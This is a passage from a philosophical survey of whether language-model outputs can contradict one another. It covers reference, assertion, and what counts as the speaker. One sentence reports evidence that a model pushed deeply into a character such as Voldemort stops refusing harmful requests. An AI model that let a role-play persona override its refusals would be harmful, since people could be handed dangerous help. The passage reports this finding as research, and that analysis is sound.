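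Nguyen and Salim (2026), in *Whether LLMs Can Navigate Beliefs and Facts Depends on How You Phrase It*, extended the test to 18 expressions. They tested ten openly available models, none of them leading ones, with prompts of the form "I believe that X. Do I believe that X?" and replaced "believe" with other expressions. They used 500 true and 500 false claims for X and always scored "Yes" as correct. The table shows four of the expressions. The gap is accuracy on true claims minus accuracy on false ones, in percentage points.

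| Expression | Relation to "I believe that X" | Does it entail X? | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| I believe that X | Same | No | 28 |
| I am certain that X | Stronger | No | 49 |
| I vaguely remember that X | Adds a claim about memory | Arguably | 50 |
| I seriously doubt that X | Opposed to it | No | −15 |

These expressions differ in content, and so do most of the others. "I was told that X" leaves open whether the user believes X, and nobody can be both 20% and 80% confident of the same thing at once. "Think" is probably the closest match for "believe", while "suppose" is more tentative. "Know", which is not on the list, would change the content in another way, because "I know that X" entails X. A model could therefore properly answer "Yes" to "Do I believe that cracking my knuckles causes arthritis?" and "No" to "Do I know that it does?"

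"Vaguely remember" may work like "know", in that nobody can remember that something happened when it did not. "No" would then be a reasonable answer when X is false, although the scoring treats it as a mistake. This cannot explain the whole pattern, because people can be certain of falsehoods and the gap for "am certain" was almost as large.

Nguyen and Salim compared true and false claims using the same expression each time, so their main result does not require the expressions to be equivalent. They conclude that the models often checked whether the claim was true instead of whether the user believed it. Where the written reasoning did this, the models answered correctly for 25.1% of the false claims, compared with 75.8% where it did not. Telling the models not to check facts raised accuracy on false claims from 48.3% to 80.7%, averaged over "believe", "think", "suppose" and "am certain".

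This makes the short answers hard to use as evidence of contradiction. Given a false statement about the First Crusade, Gemma 3 12B reasoned that the statement was false and chose "No". As an answer to the question, "No" means that the user does not suppose the statement is true, but the model's reasoning supports only the claim that the statement is false. If the same model elsewhere wrote "You suppose that this is true", a program comparing the two answers would find a contradiction, even though the model had apparently answered a different question the first time.

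Du, Wastl and colleagues (2026), in *It's Not What You Say, It's How You Say It*, tested how easily 18 small and medium-sized models accept false statements such as "The capital of France is London." They describe their 19 types of phrasing as "holding propositional content constant", but several change the content. "The capital of France might be London" makes a weaker claim, "My brother believes the capital of France is London" is about the brother's belief, and "Oh sure, everyone knows London is the capital of France" is sarcastic and suggests the opposite. Weak claims and reports of belief were among the least persuasive phrasings, as they should be, since neither asserts that London is the capital. The results for tone are better evidence that wording matters, because phrasings like "Okay sweetie, so the capital of France is London" make the same claim as the plain version and were among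 the most persuasive.

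## What the names in a model's output refer to

Two outputs can contradict each other only if their words refer to the same things. The date or the user's question usually determines what "today" or "that dose" refers to, but "Mark Twain" normally refers to the same man whoever is asking. Philosophers explain how a person's use of the name refers to Twain by what the person knows, intends or has heard from others. A model has never met anyone, and most of its training consists of predicting tokens. Some philosophers conclude that its names refer to nothing and that its sentences have no content.

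### The argument that outputs mean nothing

Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, argue as follows:

1. An expression has a literal meaning on a given occasion only if whoever produces it has suitable intentions.
2. Language models do not have those intentions.
3. So the outputs of language models have no literal meaning.

Hattiangadi and Schoubye support the first premise with an example. Sita says "A bat is stuck in the window" because she believes that a flying mammal is stuck there. Her listeners can all see that it is a cricket bat and naturally take her to mean that, which would make her statement true. Hattiangadi and Schoubye expect most people to judge that what she said is false, because she meant the animal. Her intention fixes the meaning even though another interpretation is more natural.

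They then generalise from ambiguous words to whole languages. Any string of letters could mean anything in some possible language. For example, "There is something in the boot" may be about a car in Britain but is about footwear in Canada. Something has to determine which conventions a speaker is following, and they think it is the speaker's intention, which need not be conscious. It is enough that Sita has a concept of the animal and speaks because of a thought containing that concept.

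They support the second premise with facts about how models work. "Bat" becomes the same token whether the text is about animals or cricket. The same kind of network can learn from protein sequences or brain scans, and nothing in it marks its input as language. They also cite random sampling. Sita could word an answer in many ways, all expressing the same belief, but a model can give inconsistent answers to the same question in the same context.

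Grindrod (2024) notes in *Large language models and linguistic intentionality* that attention makes a word's vector depend on the surrounding text, so "bat" produces different internal activity after "cave" than after "cricket". This difference is not an intention, but it means that the model does not lose the distinction between the two senses at the start, contrary to what the argument about "bat" suggests.

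The example also doesn't fully support the first premise. Sita's intention overrides the context, but context could still determine what a word refers to when there is no intention to override it. Suppose a user asks whether any mammals can fly, and a model answers that a bat can. Hattiangadi and Schoubye hold that nothing determines what "bat" means in this answer, and that readers choose the animal because only that reading is relevant and informative. An opponent can reply that "bat" refers to the animal here for that same reason.

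Hattiangadi and Schoubye call the meaning that readers supply *ersatz meaning*. They compare an output to an ant's trail in the sand that happens to form an English sentence. We can read the trail by pretending that an English speaker wrote it, but the trail itself has no meaning.

On this view, the Twain pair is not a contradiction, because neither output is about Twain and only the readers' interpretations conflict. The practical harm would be the same, since Mia's parents would still form incompatible beliefs about whether 120 mg is safe for her. Researchers could still count conflicts, because most readers interpret the outputs alike, but these would be conflicts between interpretations, and researchers could not conclude from them that a model had contradicted itself.

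### Reference inherited from human writers

Externalists about reference think that what a name refers to depends partly on facts outside the speaker's mind. In *Babbling Stochastic Parrots?*, Koch illustrates this by adapting one of Kripke's arguments. Martha has lived far from any news for years, and the first thing she hears about Barack Obama is a conspiracy theorist's claim that he was not born in the United States. Her only belief about Obama is false, but when she asks whether he is still alive, she is asking about Obama. On Kripke's account, her use of the name refers to him because a chain of speakers connects it to the people who first gave him the name.

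According to Kripke, someone who learns a name joins such a chain only if they intend to use it with the same reference as the person they heard it from. Someone who hears "Napoleon" and decides to give the name to a pet aardvark starts a new chain.

Mandelkern and Linzen, whom Hattiangadi and Schoubye quote at length, argue that a model's names can refer if the model belongs to our linguistic community. Its training text consists of "forms with particular histories of meaningful use", not bare shapes. They have no clear argument that models can have even a minimal version of the intention Kripke requires, but they see none against it.

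Koch argues that models don't need the intention, whose purpose is to keep the learner's use in line with earlier use. Once people have learned a name, they rarely think about whom they got it from, and the name keeps its reference unless they decide to use it differently. Training serves the same purpose in a model, because developers build the model to use words as they are used in the training text. Koch extends the argument to words such as "water", "tiger" and "money", arguing that speakers introduce them through examples and then pass them on as they do names.

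*Does ChatGPT refer with Names?* objects that training uses text only as data about which words follow which, not as sentences about people, much as someone might count the occurrences of "and" in philosophy books without caring what the philosophers meant. The essay relies partly on ChatGPT's descriptions of itself, which are weak evidence because they largely repeat what people have published about such models. Despite this objection, it concludes that outputs have meaning, because designers built the model to produce true sentences, just as people build thermostats to display true temperatures.

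The objection may put too much weight on the mechanism. Lederman and Mahowald point out in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?* that a photocopier responds to ink, not names, but "Shakespeare" on a photocopy still refers to the poet. It would do so even if the page had blown into a faulty machine. They call such reference *derivative* because it depends on what a person originally wrote.

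Models also produce sentences that nobody has written before, so Lederman and Mahowald have to explain why the whole sentence, and not just each word, has a meaning. If a program drew words at random from a library and happened to produce "Shakespeare was born in 1564", they would say that the name refers but the sentence means nothing. A language model is different because it reliably produces intelligible text from intelligible training text, and would produce gibberish if its training text were gibberish.

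Hattiangadi and Schoubye reply that if the writers of the training text had used exactly the same sentences with very different meanings, the model would have ended up with the same weights and outputs. They argue that the model therefore responds only to statistics. But a photocopier would also make the same marks whatever the writers meant, and Hattiangadi and Schoubye agree that photocopies normally keep the meaning of the original. Their thought experiment seems to show only that the meaning comes from the writers, which their opponents already believe.

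Names shared by many people are a harder problem. Hattiangadi and Schoubye note that millions of people are called Muhammad. If the name referred to whichever Muhammad had most influenced the training text, a chatbot that told a customer called Muhammad his credit score might be referring to a famous boxer. The natural answer is that the customer's details connect the name to him. *Does ChatGPT refer with Names?* describes a similar case involving an ordinary computer program. A father and son, both called Samuel, share an email account, and their bank sends an automatic message to "Samuel". The name refers to the father if he filled in the form, although nobody at the bank had either man in mind.

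If models inherit reference, their outputs can contradict each other even if the models have no beliefs, just as two encyclopedias can. Koch assumes that models have no mental states. In the Twain pair, the chains behind "Mark Twain" and "Samuel Clemens" both lead back to one man, so the outputs cannot both be true. A Fregean would also ask whether the names share a sense. Both names refer to him even if the model can't connect them, just as two names Martha had learned for Obama would both refer to Obama even if she didn't realise they named the same person.

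A contradiction also needs a meaningful "not". Inferentialists hold that following the rules for using the word is enough to give it meaning, and models generally follow them. Hattiangadi and Schoubye answer that an electrical circuit can follow the pattern of the rules for "and" without meaning anything, so a model's "and" expresses conjunction only if the sentences it joins already have contents. The same presumably applies to "not". If the other words inherit their reference, the sentences may well have the contents this requires.

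### Theories of reference adapted to machines

Cappelen and Dever (2021), in *Making AI Intelligible*, think existing theories depend too much on things only humans do, such as pointing at a baby while naming it. Their main example is SmartCredit, an imaginary program that rates loan applicants. It never points at anything, but its developers trained it on cases people had labelled "high risk" or "low risk". Cappelen and Dever suggest that this training links the program's output to the property of being high risk, much as a baptism links a name to a baby.

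For names, they adapt Evans's theory that a name refers to the main causal source of the information speakers associate with it. In Evans's example, a young man nicknamed Turnip leaves his village, and many years later the villagers mistake a newcomer for him. At first, "Turnip" still refers to the man who left, but it comes to refer to the newcomer as the villagers gather more and more information about him.

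Reference could shift like this in an AI system too. Cappelen and Dever imagine one that starts with economic data from the whole United States and gradually focuses on data from California. If it reports that "the economy" is doing well, it may be unclear which economy the phrase refers to. They favour whichever theory of reference would give the system's users the most knowledge, so the answer can depend on what the users want to know.

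This makes contradictions harder to count. If one report says that the economy is doing well and another says that it isn't, users may learn more by taking the first to be about California and the second about the whole country, since both could then be true. Cappelen and Dever use their principle to choose between general theories, not to interpret individual outputs, and they still require a causal link between an output and what it is about. These restrictions reduce the problem but probably don't remove it.

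Grindrod argues that many philosophers apply the wrong kind of theory when they ask whether a model's internal states meet the conditions for being thoughts about the world. Grindrod doubts that next-word prediction alone could meet those conditions, because a model could learn to predict a language whose words referred to nothing. But words in a public language already have meanings when a new user starts using them, so using a word meaningfully may require less than having a thought.

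Grindrod applies two theories of this kind. In the first, Evans distinguishes the producers of a naming practice, who know the name's bearer and supply information about them, from consumers, who rely on that information. Nearly everyone alive is a consumer of the name "Aristotle". On Grindrod's reading, this theory allows models to use names meaningfully but not to be producers. The second theory, from the philosopher Ruth Millikan, explains a word's meaning by its function, which is roughly the effect that has led people to keep using it. Grindrod concludes that model outputs are meaningful on this theory too.

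### Names for new things

Inheritance cannot explain how a name refers to something if no human writer has used the name for that thing. Lederman and Mahowald call this the *novel reference problem*. They asked GPT-4 to choose a real historical figure, invent a new name for the person, and give some facts about them. GPT-4 wrote about "Marion Starlight", who published a pamphlet against the French monarchy, was involved in the Committee of Public Safety, and was executed during the Thermidorian Reaction. The name seems to refer to Robespierre, but presumably nobody in the training text called him that.

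In a second example, a model draws a new picture out of keyboard characters, names parts of it, and describes the picture using those names. No earlier text could refer to those parts, because they did not exist until the model drew them. Lederman and Mahowald consider four groups of people whose intentions might give the new names a reference, and find a difficulty with each:

| Whose intentions? | Difficulty |
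|---|---|
| People who rated the model's answers during training | Models without this training could probably do the task too |
| The developers | One team might build a model as a chatbot and another might build the same model to measure sentence probabilities, and it would be odd if only the first model's names referred |
| The user who wrote the prompt | A random process could produce the same prompt by chance, with no user involved |
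| The reader | If readers can supply the meaning, it is hard to explain why words that the wind forms in sand have none |

They regard the last option as the most promising of the four. Cappelen and Dever's version can deny meaning to words the wind forms in sand, because we learn nothing from them. But Lederman and Mahowald object that it would apparently give linguistic meaning to a frog's croak that sounded like "rain" and reliably came the night before wet weather.

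The problem disappears if models have intentions, since people introduce names by intending to refer to something. Lederman and Mahowald point out that some philosophers attribute intentions to any system whose behaviour those intentions explain well, which is close to Chalmers's approach to quasi-belief. Lederman and Mahowald also have some sympathy for the simpler position that names a model inherits refer but names it invents do not. Grindrod's reading of Evans suggests a similar view. If a model can't be a producer, a name it invents may have no producer until a person looks at the picture and starts talking about what it shows.

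We can often check for a contradiction without settling this. The text around "Marion Starlight" describes Robespierre closely enough that we can replace the name with the description. If a later output in the same conversation said that Marion Starlight died peacefully in old age, it would conflict with the earlier claim that the person described was executed.

### The same name in a second conversation

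Suppose a model draws a harbour, names the largest boat Orvelle, and writes "Orvelle has two masts." In another conversation, the same model writes "Orvelle does not have two masts." Whether the second output denies the first depends on how the name got into the second conversation:

| What happens in the second conversation | What "Orvelle" refers to there | Do the outputs conflict? |
|---|---|---|
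| The model draws a new harbour and names a boat in it, with no access to the first conversation | The boat in the new picture | No |
| The user pastes in the first picture and its description | The boat in the first picture | Yes |
| The service's memory supplies a note about the first picture | The boat in the first picture | Yes |
| A user who remembers the first picture asks how many masts Orvelle has | The boat in the first picture | Yes |

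These answers assume that new names can refer. In the last row, the model has no information about the boat and is presumably guessing. But it gets the name from the user's question and can use it to refer to the boat, as Martha can refer to Obama.

In the first row, the two uses of "Orvelle" refer to different boats, even though the same weights produced both. The weights may well make "Orvelle" a likely choice whenever a user asks for a boat, but that only explains why the names match. Similarly, if two couples find the name Olivia in the same book and give it to their daughters, the girls are still two different people. The second "Orvelle" could refer to the first boat only if something passed the name on from the first conversation. Koch notes that most models do not learn from the prompts they receive, so a name they pick up in a chat keeps its reference only within that chat. If a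 developer later trained a new model on the first conversation, that model could inherit the name in the usual way.

We reach the same answer if we attribute intentions to the model. Nothing it does in the second conversation depends on the first boat, so saying that it intended to refer to that boat would not explain any of its behaviour.

A name from the training text, however, has the same history behind it in every conversation, because a copy of the weights preserves whatever training put there. It therefore seems clear that "Mark Twain" refers to the same person each time, and we cannot explain away the Twain pair by saying that each conversation has its own Twain. Cappelen and Dever raise a harder case, asking whether a program that learned to recognise ducks in Oslo is still about ducks when someone emails a copy to Austin. They find it plausible that many questions of this kind have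 no answer until speakers settle on one.

Two outputs can still conflict when a model introduces the same name separately in each. Suppose it independently chooses "Marion Starlight" as a name for Robespierre in two conversations, and writes in one that Starlight was executed and in the other that Starlight was not. Nothing connects the two uses of the name, but if both refer to Robespierre, the outputs cannot both be true.

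## Whether the same speaker asserted both

A playwright doesn't contradict herself when two of her characters make contradictory claims about the same person, because she asserts neither claim and the characters are different speakers. Similarly, a language model may write a sentence as part of a performance, without asserting it. Even when the model isn't performing, it is unclear who or what the speaker is, so two outputs may not have the same speaker.

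### Moore's paradox and the norms of assertion

"It is raining, but I don't believe that it is" sounds absurd, although it could easily be true, since people often don't know that it is raining. The philosopher G. E. Moore discussed such sentences in 1942. "It is raining, but you don't believe it" and "It rained yesterday, but I didn't believe it then" both sound normal. Moore argued that anyone who asserts something implies that they believe or know it, so the second half of the absurd sentence contradicts what the speaker implied by asserting the first half.

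Many philosophers turn this into a norm, a rule about when someone may properly assert something. Under a belief norm, people should assert only what they believe, and under a justification norm, only what they have good grounds for. Suppose someone has read the inspection results for a glass skywalk and crossed it many times, but still can't believe it will hold. The justification norm allows her to say "The skywalk is safe", but the belief norm doesn't.

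Either norm explains why self-contradiction is a fault. If someone asserts a claim and its denial without changing their mind, they either fail to believe one of the two or have inconsistent beliefs, and the same evidence cannot be good grounds for both. Someone who reads two conflicting sentences aloud does not commit this fault, because reading aloud only requires saying what is on the page.

### Whether a model asserts anything

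Almotahari (2025), in *Cooperative Speech, Semantic Competence, and AI*, argues that current language models cannot assert anything. The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Cooperative speakers have *discursive respect*. They are disposed to take the other person's goal in the conversation into account and to speak accordingly.
2. In a joint activity, anyone who receives this respect owes it in return.
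3. We owe none to language models. Someone who walks off while a friend is in mid-sentence should apologise, but someone who closes a browser tab while a chatbot is answering has wronged nobody.
4. So models do not have discursive respect for us, and they are not cooperative speakers.
5. Asserting requires the ability to pass on knowledge as people do in the best cases, which involve cooperation.
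6. So models cannot assert.

Step 2 has exceptions, as Almotahari accepts. An adult can have discursive respect for a toddler who owes none in return, because the conversation's success depends mostly on the adult. The same might be true of a model that has to work out what a confused user wants to know. Almotahari also suggests that we owe models nothing because nobody can make them feel small. But discursive respect, as defined in step 1, is only a disposition to attend to someone's goals and speak accordingly, and something could have that disposition without being capable of hurt. Almotahari would reply that a disposition that created no obligations would be a different attitude. Then the argument depends on a moral claim about respect, and it is less clear why passing on knowledge should require respect of that kind.

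Freiman and Miller, whom Almotahari quotes, ask why an airport announcement should count as an assertion when an employee makes it but not when a computer does. Passengers learn the same thing from both. Almotahari answers that they may learn it from the computer in a different way, as we learn the time from a reliable clock without anyone vouching for it.

Butlin and Viebahn set two other requirements in *AI assertion*. An entity's outputs must have the function of describing things, and the agents it deals with must be able to sanction it. A model that has only learned to continue text fails the first requirement. The second is harder to apply to a chatbot. A user can complain about a false answer and receive an apology, but the complaint normally has no effect on the next user's conversation.

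Perhaps the company asserts things through its chatbot, as it might through a human spokesperson. The company would then be the speaker in every conversation, and it would have contradicted itself by giving Mia's parents conflicting answers. Löhr (2025), in *Chatbots and Speech Act Responsibility Gaps*, argues that this approach fails to explain who is responsible for what a chatbot says. The responsibility seems to belong to the chatbot itself, so we must either deny that chatbots speak or broaden our idea of responsibility.

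In *Fictionalism about Chatbots*, Mallory (2023) instead treats talking to a chatbot as a game of make-believe. Users can still "export" claims from the game into their daily lives, much as they take information from a measuring device. On this account, when two outputs conflict, at least one is wrong, but the chatbot has not contradicted itself, just as a thermometer that gives two conflicting readings has not.

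Even if one of these sceptical accounts is right, we can still separate answers from performances. Almotahari discusses the term "quasi-assertion" for outputs that supposedly pass on information as assertions do, whatever produces them. An answer to a factual question would be a quasi-assertion, but a line in a requested poem would not. That distinction is enough for the assertion condition, just as quasi-belief is enough for many questions about belief.

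### Asserting a sentence and reading it aloud

Zheng, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Assertion and Belief*, used Moore's paradox to test whether models distinguish asserting a sentence from merely saying it. They tested 11 openly available models and Claude Haiku 5.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models. They took 200 simple claims, such as "The side gate is closed", and added "but that's okay", "but it isn't" or "but I don't believe that". They then asked the models whether what a speaker called Robin had said made sense. Overall, the models accepted the ordinary sentences most often, the contradictions least often, and Moore's sentences, which end in "but I don't believe that", at a rate in between, as people do. Rewording Moore's sentences generally did not make them more acceptable.

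In the next version, a teacher asks each pupil to read out the sentence on a worksheet and add a comment, and Robin says, "The side gate is closed, but I don't believe that." Robin is now asserting only the second half. The table shows how many percentage points this change added to the share of "makes sense" answers.

| What Robin says | Models answering directly | Models reasoning first |
|---|---|---|
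| Moore's sentence, with its first half on the worksheet | +40 | +53 |
| An ordinary sentence | +15 | +6 |
| "It's my turn, but I don't believe that" | +10 | −4 |

In the last row, the first half of the sentence is not on the worksheet, so Robin is still asserting it and the sentence should still sound odd. The small changes in that row suggest that most of the models were responding to what Robin was reading, and that the classroom setting alone had little effect.

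Zheng and colleagues also asked the models to rate how likely Robin was to say various sentences in each of 12 situations. Separately, they told the models what Robin had said and asked which situation she was likely to be in. A consistent listener should consider only situations in which a speaker would say that sentence. Many of the models did not. If Robin had good evidence that the gate was closed but believed it was open, they predicted that she would follow the belief norm and say that it was not closed. Their ratings ruled out Moore's sentence in that situation, but when told that Robin had said it, they rated the same situation as a possible explanation.

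Reasoning made this mismatch more common. Depending on the model family, models acting as listeners accepted between 2% and 34% of the situations they had ruled out as speakers when they answered without reasoning, and between 27% and 58% when they reasoned first. The Qwen models and Haiku named Moore in more than 89% of their written reasoning, so they may have been applying a learned rule about Moore's paradox instead of reasoning about Robin.

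These judgements show that most of the models can tell when someone is only reading a sentence aloud, and a model needs to make a similar distinction to keep track of a role. But the judgements are all about Robin, so they do not show that the models' own outputs follow a norm of assertion.

### Speaking as Aristotle

In the Aristotle pair, a model writes "The Earth orbits the Sun" in its usual voice and "The Earth does not move" while playing Aristotle. The second output is more like Robin's reading than like an answer. The user asked what Aristotle would say, and the output fulfills that request even though it is false. If the user ends the role-play and asks whether the Earth really stands still, a capable model will say that it orbits the Sun. The model has asserted only that the Earth orbits the Sun, so it has not contradicted itself.

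A model playing a role can still assert things. Suppose a teacher has the model play Aristotle for a history class, and it says "I was born in Stagira." The pupils should be able to conclude that Aristotle was born there. If the model told another class, in its usual voice, that he was not, it would be asserting both a claim and its denial. It seems to matter what the user can reasonably take the model to vouch for. A user who did not know that the company had told the model to play Aristotle could reasonably take even the line about the Earth as a factual answer.

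Beckmann and Butlin distinguish roles, which are fairly superficial, from personas, which change a model's behaviour on almost every subject. They cite evidence that a helpful assistant playing Voldemort still refuses harmful requests, but that a model pushed more deeply into the character does not. An assistant that is only playing a role can disown the character's lines. If nothing in a model's behaviour marks its lines as a performance, they look more like assertions, perhaps by a different speaker. Measurements of a model's internal activity, covered in a later section, may also help distinguish the two cases.

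### Models, machines, instances and threads

Beckmann and Butlin explain that Chalmers sets out five things to look for in the entity a user talks to. It should process the user's words and produce the replies, persist through the conversation, be coherent in its apparent beliefs and desires, have the quasi-beliefs it appears to have, and be a single unified system.

The model itself, meaning its architecture and weights, is a poor candidate for the speaker. It is an abstract function that stays the same throughout a conversation, and it behaves very differently in different contexts. A particular machine is no better a candidate, because successive replies in one conversation might come from machines in New York, Texas and California, and each machine handles many conversations at once.

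An instance avoids these problems because it belongs to one conversation rather than one machine. But some services switch models partway through a conversation, for example from a standard model to one that reasons at length. Chalmers therefore favours the *thread*, a series of instances in which each takes over the conversation's record from the one before. A thread continues when the model changes, which fits the view of a user who did not notice the switch and would say they had been talking to one interlocutor throughout.

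Beckmann and Butlin object that the new model receives only the text. As a model processes text, it stores lists of numbers that its attention layers reuse later, and a different model cannot use them. In one experiment they describe, Claude had to write a line to rhyme with "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". Activity representing "rabbit" appeared before Claude began the line, and this plan steered the line towards that word. If another model took over after "His hunger", it would have to form its own plan and might end the line with "habit" instead. Beckmann and Butlin conclude that such a conversation contains two minds in succession, so they prefer the instance to the thread.

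Beckmann and Butlin's own view faces a similar difficulty. When a conversation moves to another machine, the same model usually rereads the transcript and recomputes its stored numbers. Beckmann and Butlin think the instance can survive this because the new numbers are almost identical to the originals. But if almost identical is close enough, the instance might also survive a slight update to the model, and it is hard to say how large a change would make it a different speaker.

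The philosopher Jonathan Birch denies that there is any lasting speaker. *Chuck, Wilson and the emergence of artificial minds in human-AI conversations* (Keeling and Street, 2026) explains that he regards each step in a conversation as a separate processing event, often in a different data centre. Only the text connects these events, and he thinks this is not enough to make a lasting speaker. The strongest objection to his view is that the stored numbers can carry plans and other information that the text leaves out.

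*Are LLMs persisting interlocutors* makes a different objection, using an example from Chalmers. An Amazon shopping cart also runs on machines around the world, and few people would conclude that there is no lasting cart. But a cart only has to keep a list of items, while Birch is asking for the kind of connection that joins a person's earlier thoughts to their later ones.

### Personas and characters

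Even if one speaker lasts for the whole conversation, it can behave inconsistently, because the model's persona may change along the way. Lu and colleagues, as described by Beckmann and Butlin, had three openly available models answer questions in 275 roles and compared the models' internal activity across roles. The main direction of variation ran from assistant-like roles such as teacher and librarian to roles such as ghost and demon. In one conversation, a model gradually began to describe itself as conscious, and its activity drifted away from the assistant end. When the researchers kept its activity near that end, this behaviour disappeared.

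Beckmann and Butlin then tested how such a persona carries over from one reply to the next. They took a conversation of this kind and edited the numbers stored for the model's own messages, leaving the text unchanged. They asked "who are you?" ten times with the edit and ten times without. The model called itself a "ghost in the machine" every time without the edit and a "language model" every time with it.

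On one proposed view, a speaker is the part of a conversation in which one persona is active, so a drastic enough change in persona brings in a new speaker. This makes each speaker more coherent. The main objection is that the new persona has access to everything stored while the old one was active. The railway worker Phineas Gage became impulsive and difficult after an iron rod passed through his brain, but he kept his memories, and most people regard him as the same man.

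On another view, the speaker is the set of mechanisms in a model that produce a particular persona. The same assistant would then speak in every conversation where that persona is active. Someone who lost a long conversation with a distinctive persona, and later got the model to produce that persona again, might well feel that they had found the same individual. But no memories connect the two conversations. If users told the persona conflicting things in them, it could believe both *p* and not-*p*. Beckmann and Butlin reply that this is no stranger than a person believing different things at different times because of different experiences. Their view also requires personas to have clear boundaries, and there is only partial evidence that they do.

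Keeling and Street locate the speaker in the interaction between user and model. They follow the philosopher Daniel Dennett in holding that something has beliefs if attributing beliefs to it predicts its behaviour more efficiently than a lower-level description would. In a game of *Dungeons & Dragons*, Roberta plays a Ruthless Queen. Her friend Callum could predict the game by attributing desires to the Queen, but attributing desires to Roberta also explains what happens when she drops the role, so there is no need to suppose that the Queen has her own mind.

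Keeling and Street argue that a chatbot's character is different because the underlying model has no unified psychology and so is not a player like Roberta. The character can also survive a change of model, as the Dread Pirate Roberts in *The Princess Bride* is played by several men in turn. The claim that there is no player is the weakest part of the argument. It rests partly on early evidence that trained models produce psychologically unintelligible text outside ordinary dialogue, which does not rule out a unified psychology within dialogue.

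Their comparison also applies to the Aristotle pair. The assistant persona can drop the role and comment on what Aristotle said, so its relation to Aristotle is much like Roberta's to the Queen. We therefore don't need to count Aristotle as a second speaker.

### What "I" refers to

When people speak, "I" refers to the speaker. Shanahan (2025), in *Palatable Conceptions of Disembodied Being*, lists several things it might refer to in a model's output, including the underlying model, the running process that serves many users, the part of that process serving one user, and the model together with the saved state of one conversation. Shanahan thinks we do not have to choose the same one on every occasion.

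For example, a model might respond to a correction by saying "I am still learning, and our interaction will help me to improve." Any improvement would come from later training, so "I" has to refer to something beyond the conversation. In another example, a model says it was speaking figuratively when it said it was happy, and the user objects that a few minutes ago, in another window, it claimed to feel happiness like a human. The model could reasonably deny having said that, and "I" would then refer to something confined to the current conversation.

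Some models distinguish their own messages from other text in a conversation. In *Where Is the "Self" of a Large Language Model?*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) placed the same text in a conversation as the model's own message, as the user's message or as a system instruction. In 13 of 25 openly available models, internal activity distinguished the model's own message from the other two. Seven of these models also identified the message as their own when asked who wrote it. When the researchers edited this activity in six models, all six largely stopped identifying their own messages as theirs.

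The text's position in the conversation mattered, not whether the model being tested had written it. If a model that draws this distinction took over a thread partway through, it would probably treat its predecessor's messages as its own. This fits the view that the speaker is Chalmers's thread better than the view that it is the instance, although treating a message as its own does not prove that the model wrote it.

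### The browsing pair

Suppose one deployment of a model has a search tool and writes "I can browse the web", while another lacks one and writes "I cannot browse the web". If the two outputs have different speakers, "I" refers to a different thing in each, so their contents do not conflict. The contents of the dose pair can conflict no matter who is speaking.

Whether the outputs conflict also depends on what "can" means. A librarian who has access to a database only at work can correctly say "I can search it" in the office and "I can't search it" at home. If "can" covers only what the model can do with its current tools, both outputs are true even if they have the same speaker. They conflict only if "can" refers to something that does not depend on those tools, such as the skill needed to use a browser.

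The table shows when the two outputs would be a self-contradiction. The last two columns cover cases where both appear in one conversation, with the same tools throughout and no sign that the second corrects the first.

| Speaker | Two deployments | One conversation | One conversation, with a switch of model in between |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Only if "can" ignores the tools | Yes | No |
| Machine running the model | Only if one machine produced both and "can" ignores the tools | Only if one machine produced both | No |
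| Instance | No | Yes | No |
| Thread | No | Yes | Yes |
| Persona within one conversation | No | Yes, unless the persona changed | No |
| Persona across conversations | Only if "can" ignores the tools | Yes, unless the persona changed | No |
| Keeling and Street's character | No | Yes, unless the character changed | Yes, if the character survives |
| No lasting speaker | No | No | No |

The second row is a good reason not to count a machine as the speaker. If we did, whether two outputs contradicted each other would depend on how the company happened to distribute work among its servers.

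A user who asks "Can you browse the web?" usually wants to know what the model can do for them now. On that reading, the original pair is not a self-contradiction under any of these views. If the model had a working search tool and still wrote "I cannot browse the web", the output would be false, but we could show that without comparing it with output from another deployment.

### Whether small speakers make contradiction impossible

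If the processing behind each token were a separate speaker, no speaker could contradict itself, because none would complete two conflicting sentences. But none would complete "It is raining" either, so this choice would also rule out ordinary assertions. If each reply had its own speaker, a speaker could contradict itself within a reply but not across replies. If a user objected, "But you said the dose was safe," the response would come from a different speaker than the one that made the claim.

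Requiring a speaker to persist therefore leads us to pick larger speakers, while requiring it to be coherent leads us to pick smaller ones. If we counted a new speaker whenever two outputs conflicted, every speaker would be consistent by definition. People make a similar mistake with Frege's test when they treat every conflict as evidence of two contents. We need evidence of a new speaker other than the conflict itself. For example, the service might have switched models, or the persona might have changed in ways that show up on unrelated subjects. A single conflict is not enough, because even people with broadly coherent beliefs sometimes contradict themselves.

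A definition of the speaker can also be too broad. If the model counts as the same speaker in every conversation, it contradicts itself whenever two users give it conflicting documents and it accepts what each document says. Yet each output may be a reasonable response to the evidence in its own conversation.

For most purposes, it seems best to treat a speaker as lasting for one conversation. That is long enough for a user to hold it to an earlier answer, and for it to contradict itself. Treating the speaker as an instance or as a thread gives the same result unless the service switches models. On either view, the conflicting answers to Mia's parents are a disagreement between two speakers, much as two doctors with the same training might disagree, but at least one answer is still wrong.

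If the speaker is a persona that spans conversations, it contradicted itself in those answers. Beckmann and Butlin's appeal to different experiences does not explain the conflict, because both parents gave the same details about Mia. The conflict might instead come from random sampling or a small difference in wording. If such conflicts were common, we would have reason to doubt that the persona had any settled quasi-belief about the dose. Researchers can investigate this by measuring how often answers from separate conversations agree.

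## Belief as a pattern in behaviour

Chalmers's definition of quasi-belief comes from interpretationism, a view of belief whose prominent defenders include Daniel Dennett and Donald Davidson. On this view, as Goldstein and Levinstein explain in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, a system's desires are the goals its actions promote, and its beliefs are whatever would have to be true for those actions to promote them. What happens inside the system is not directly relevant to whether it has these beliefs and desires. On the rival view, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls representationalism, believing something requires having a mental representation with that content.

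Smolin and Wilder quote a definition of interpretationism from Simon Goldstein and Harvey Lederman. It amounts to this:

a system has certain beliefs and desires if and only if we can predict its actions well enough by assuming that it is rational and has them.

Two outputs then express the same belief if attributing a single belief to the model predicts both. For example, attributing the belief that Paris is the capital of France predicts both outputs in the capital pair.

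Because we attribute beliefs and desires together, one belief can also explain outputs that seem to conflict. If a model believes that the Earth moves and wants to do what its user asks, we can predict both outputs in the Aristotle pair. But we could reconcile almost any two outputs by inventing a suitable desire. If a model gave Mia's parents opposite answers, for example, we could say that it believes the dose is safe and wants to frighten one of them. We can guard against this by requiring an attribution to predict behaviour we have not yet seen.

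### One hidden number

Smolin and Wilder based their test on that requirement. They gave nine models 500 cases in each of three settings. Each case has a yes-or-no unknown, and the prompt contains the evidence about it.

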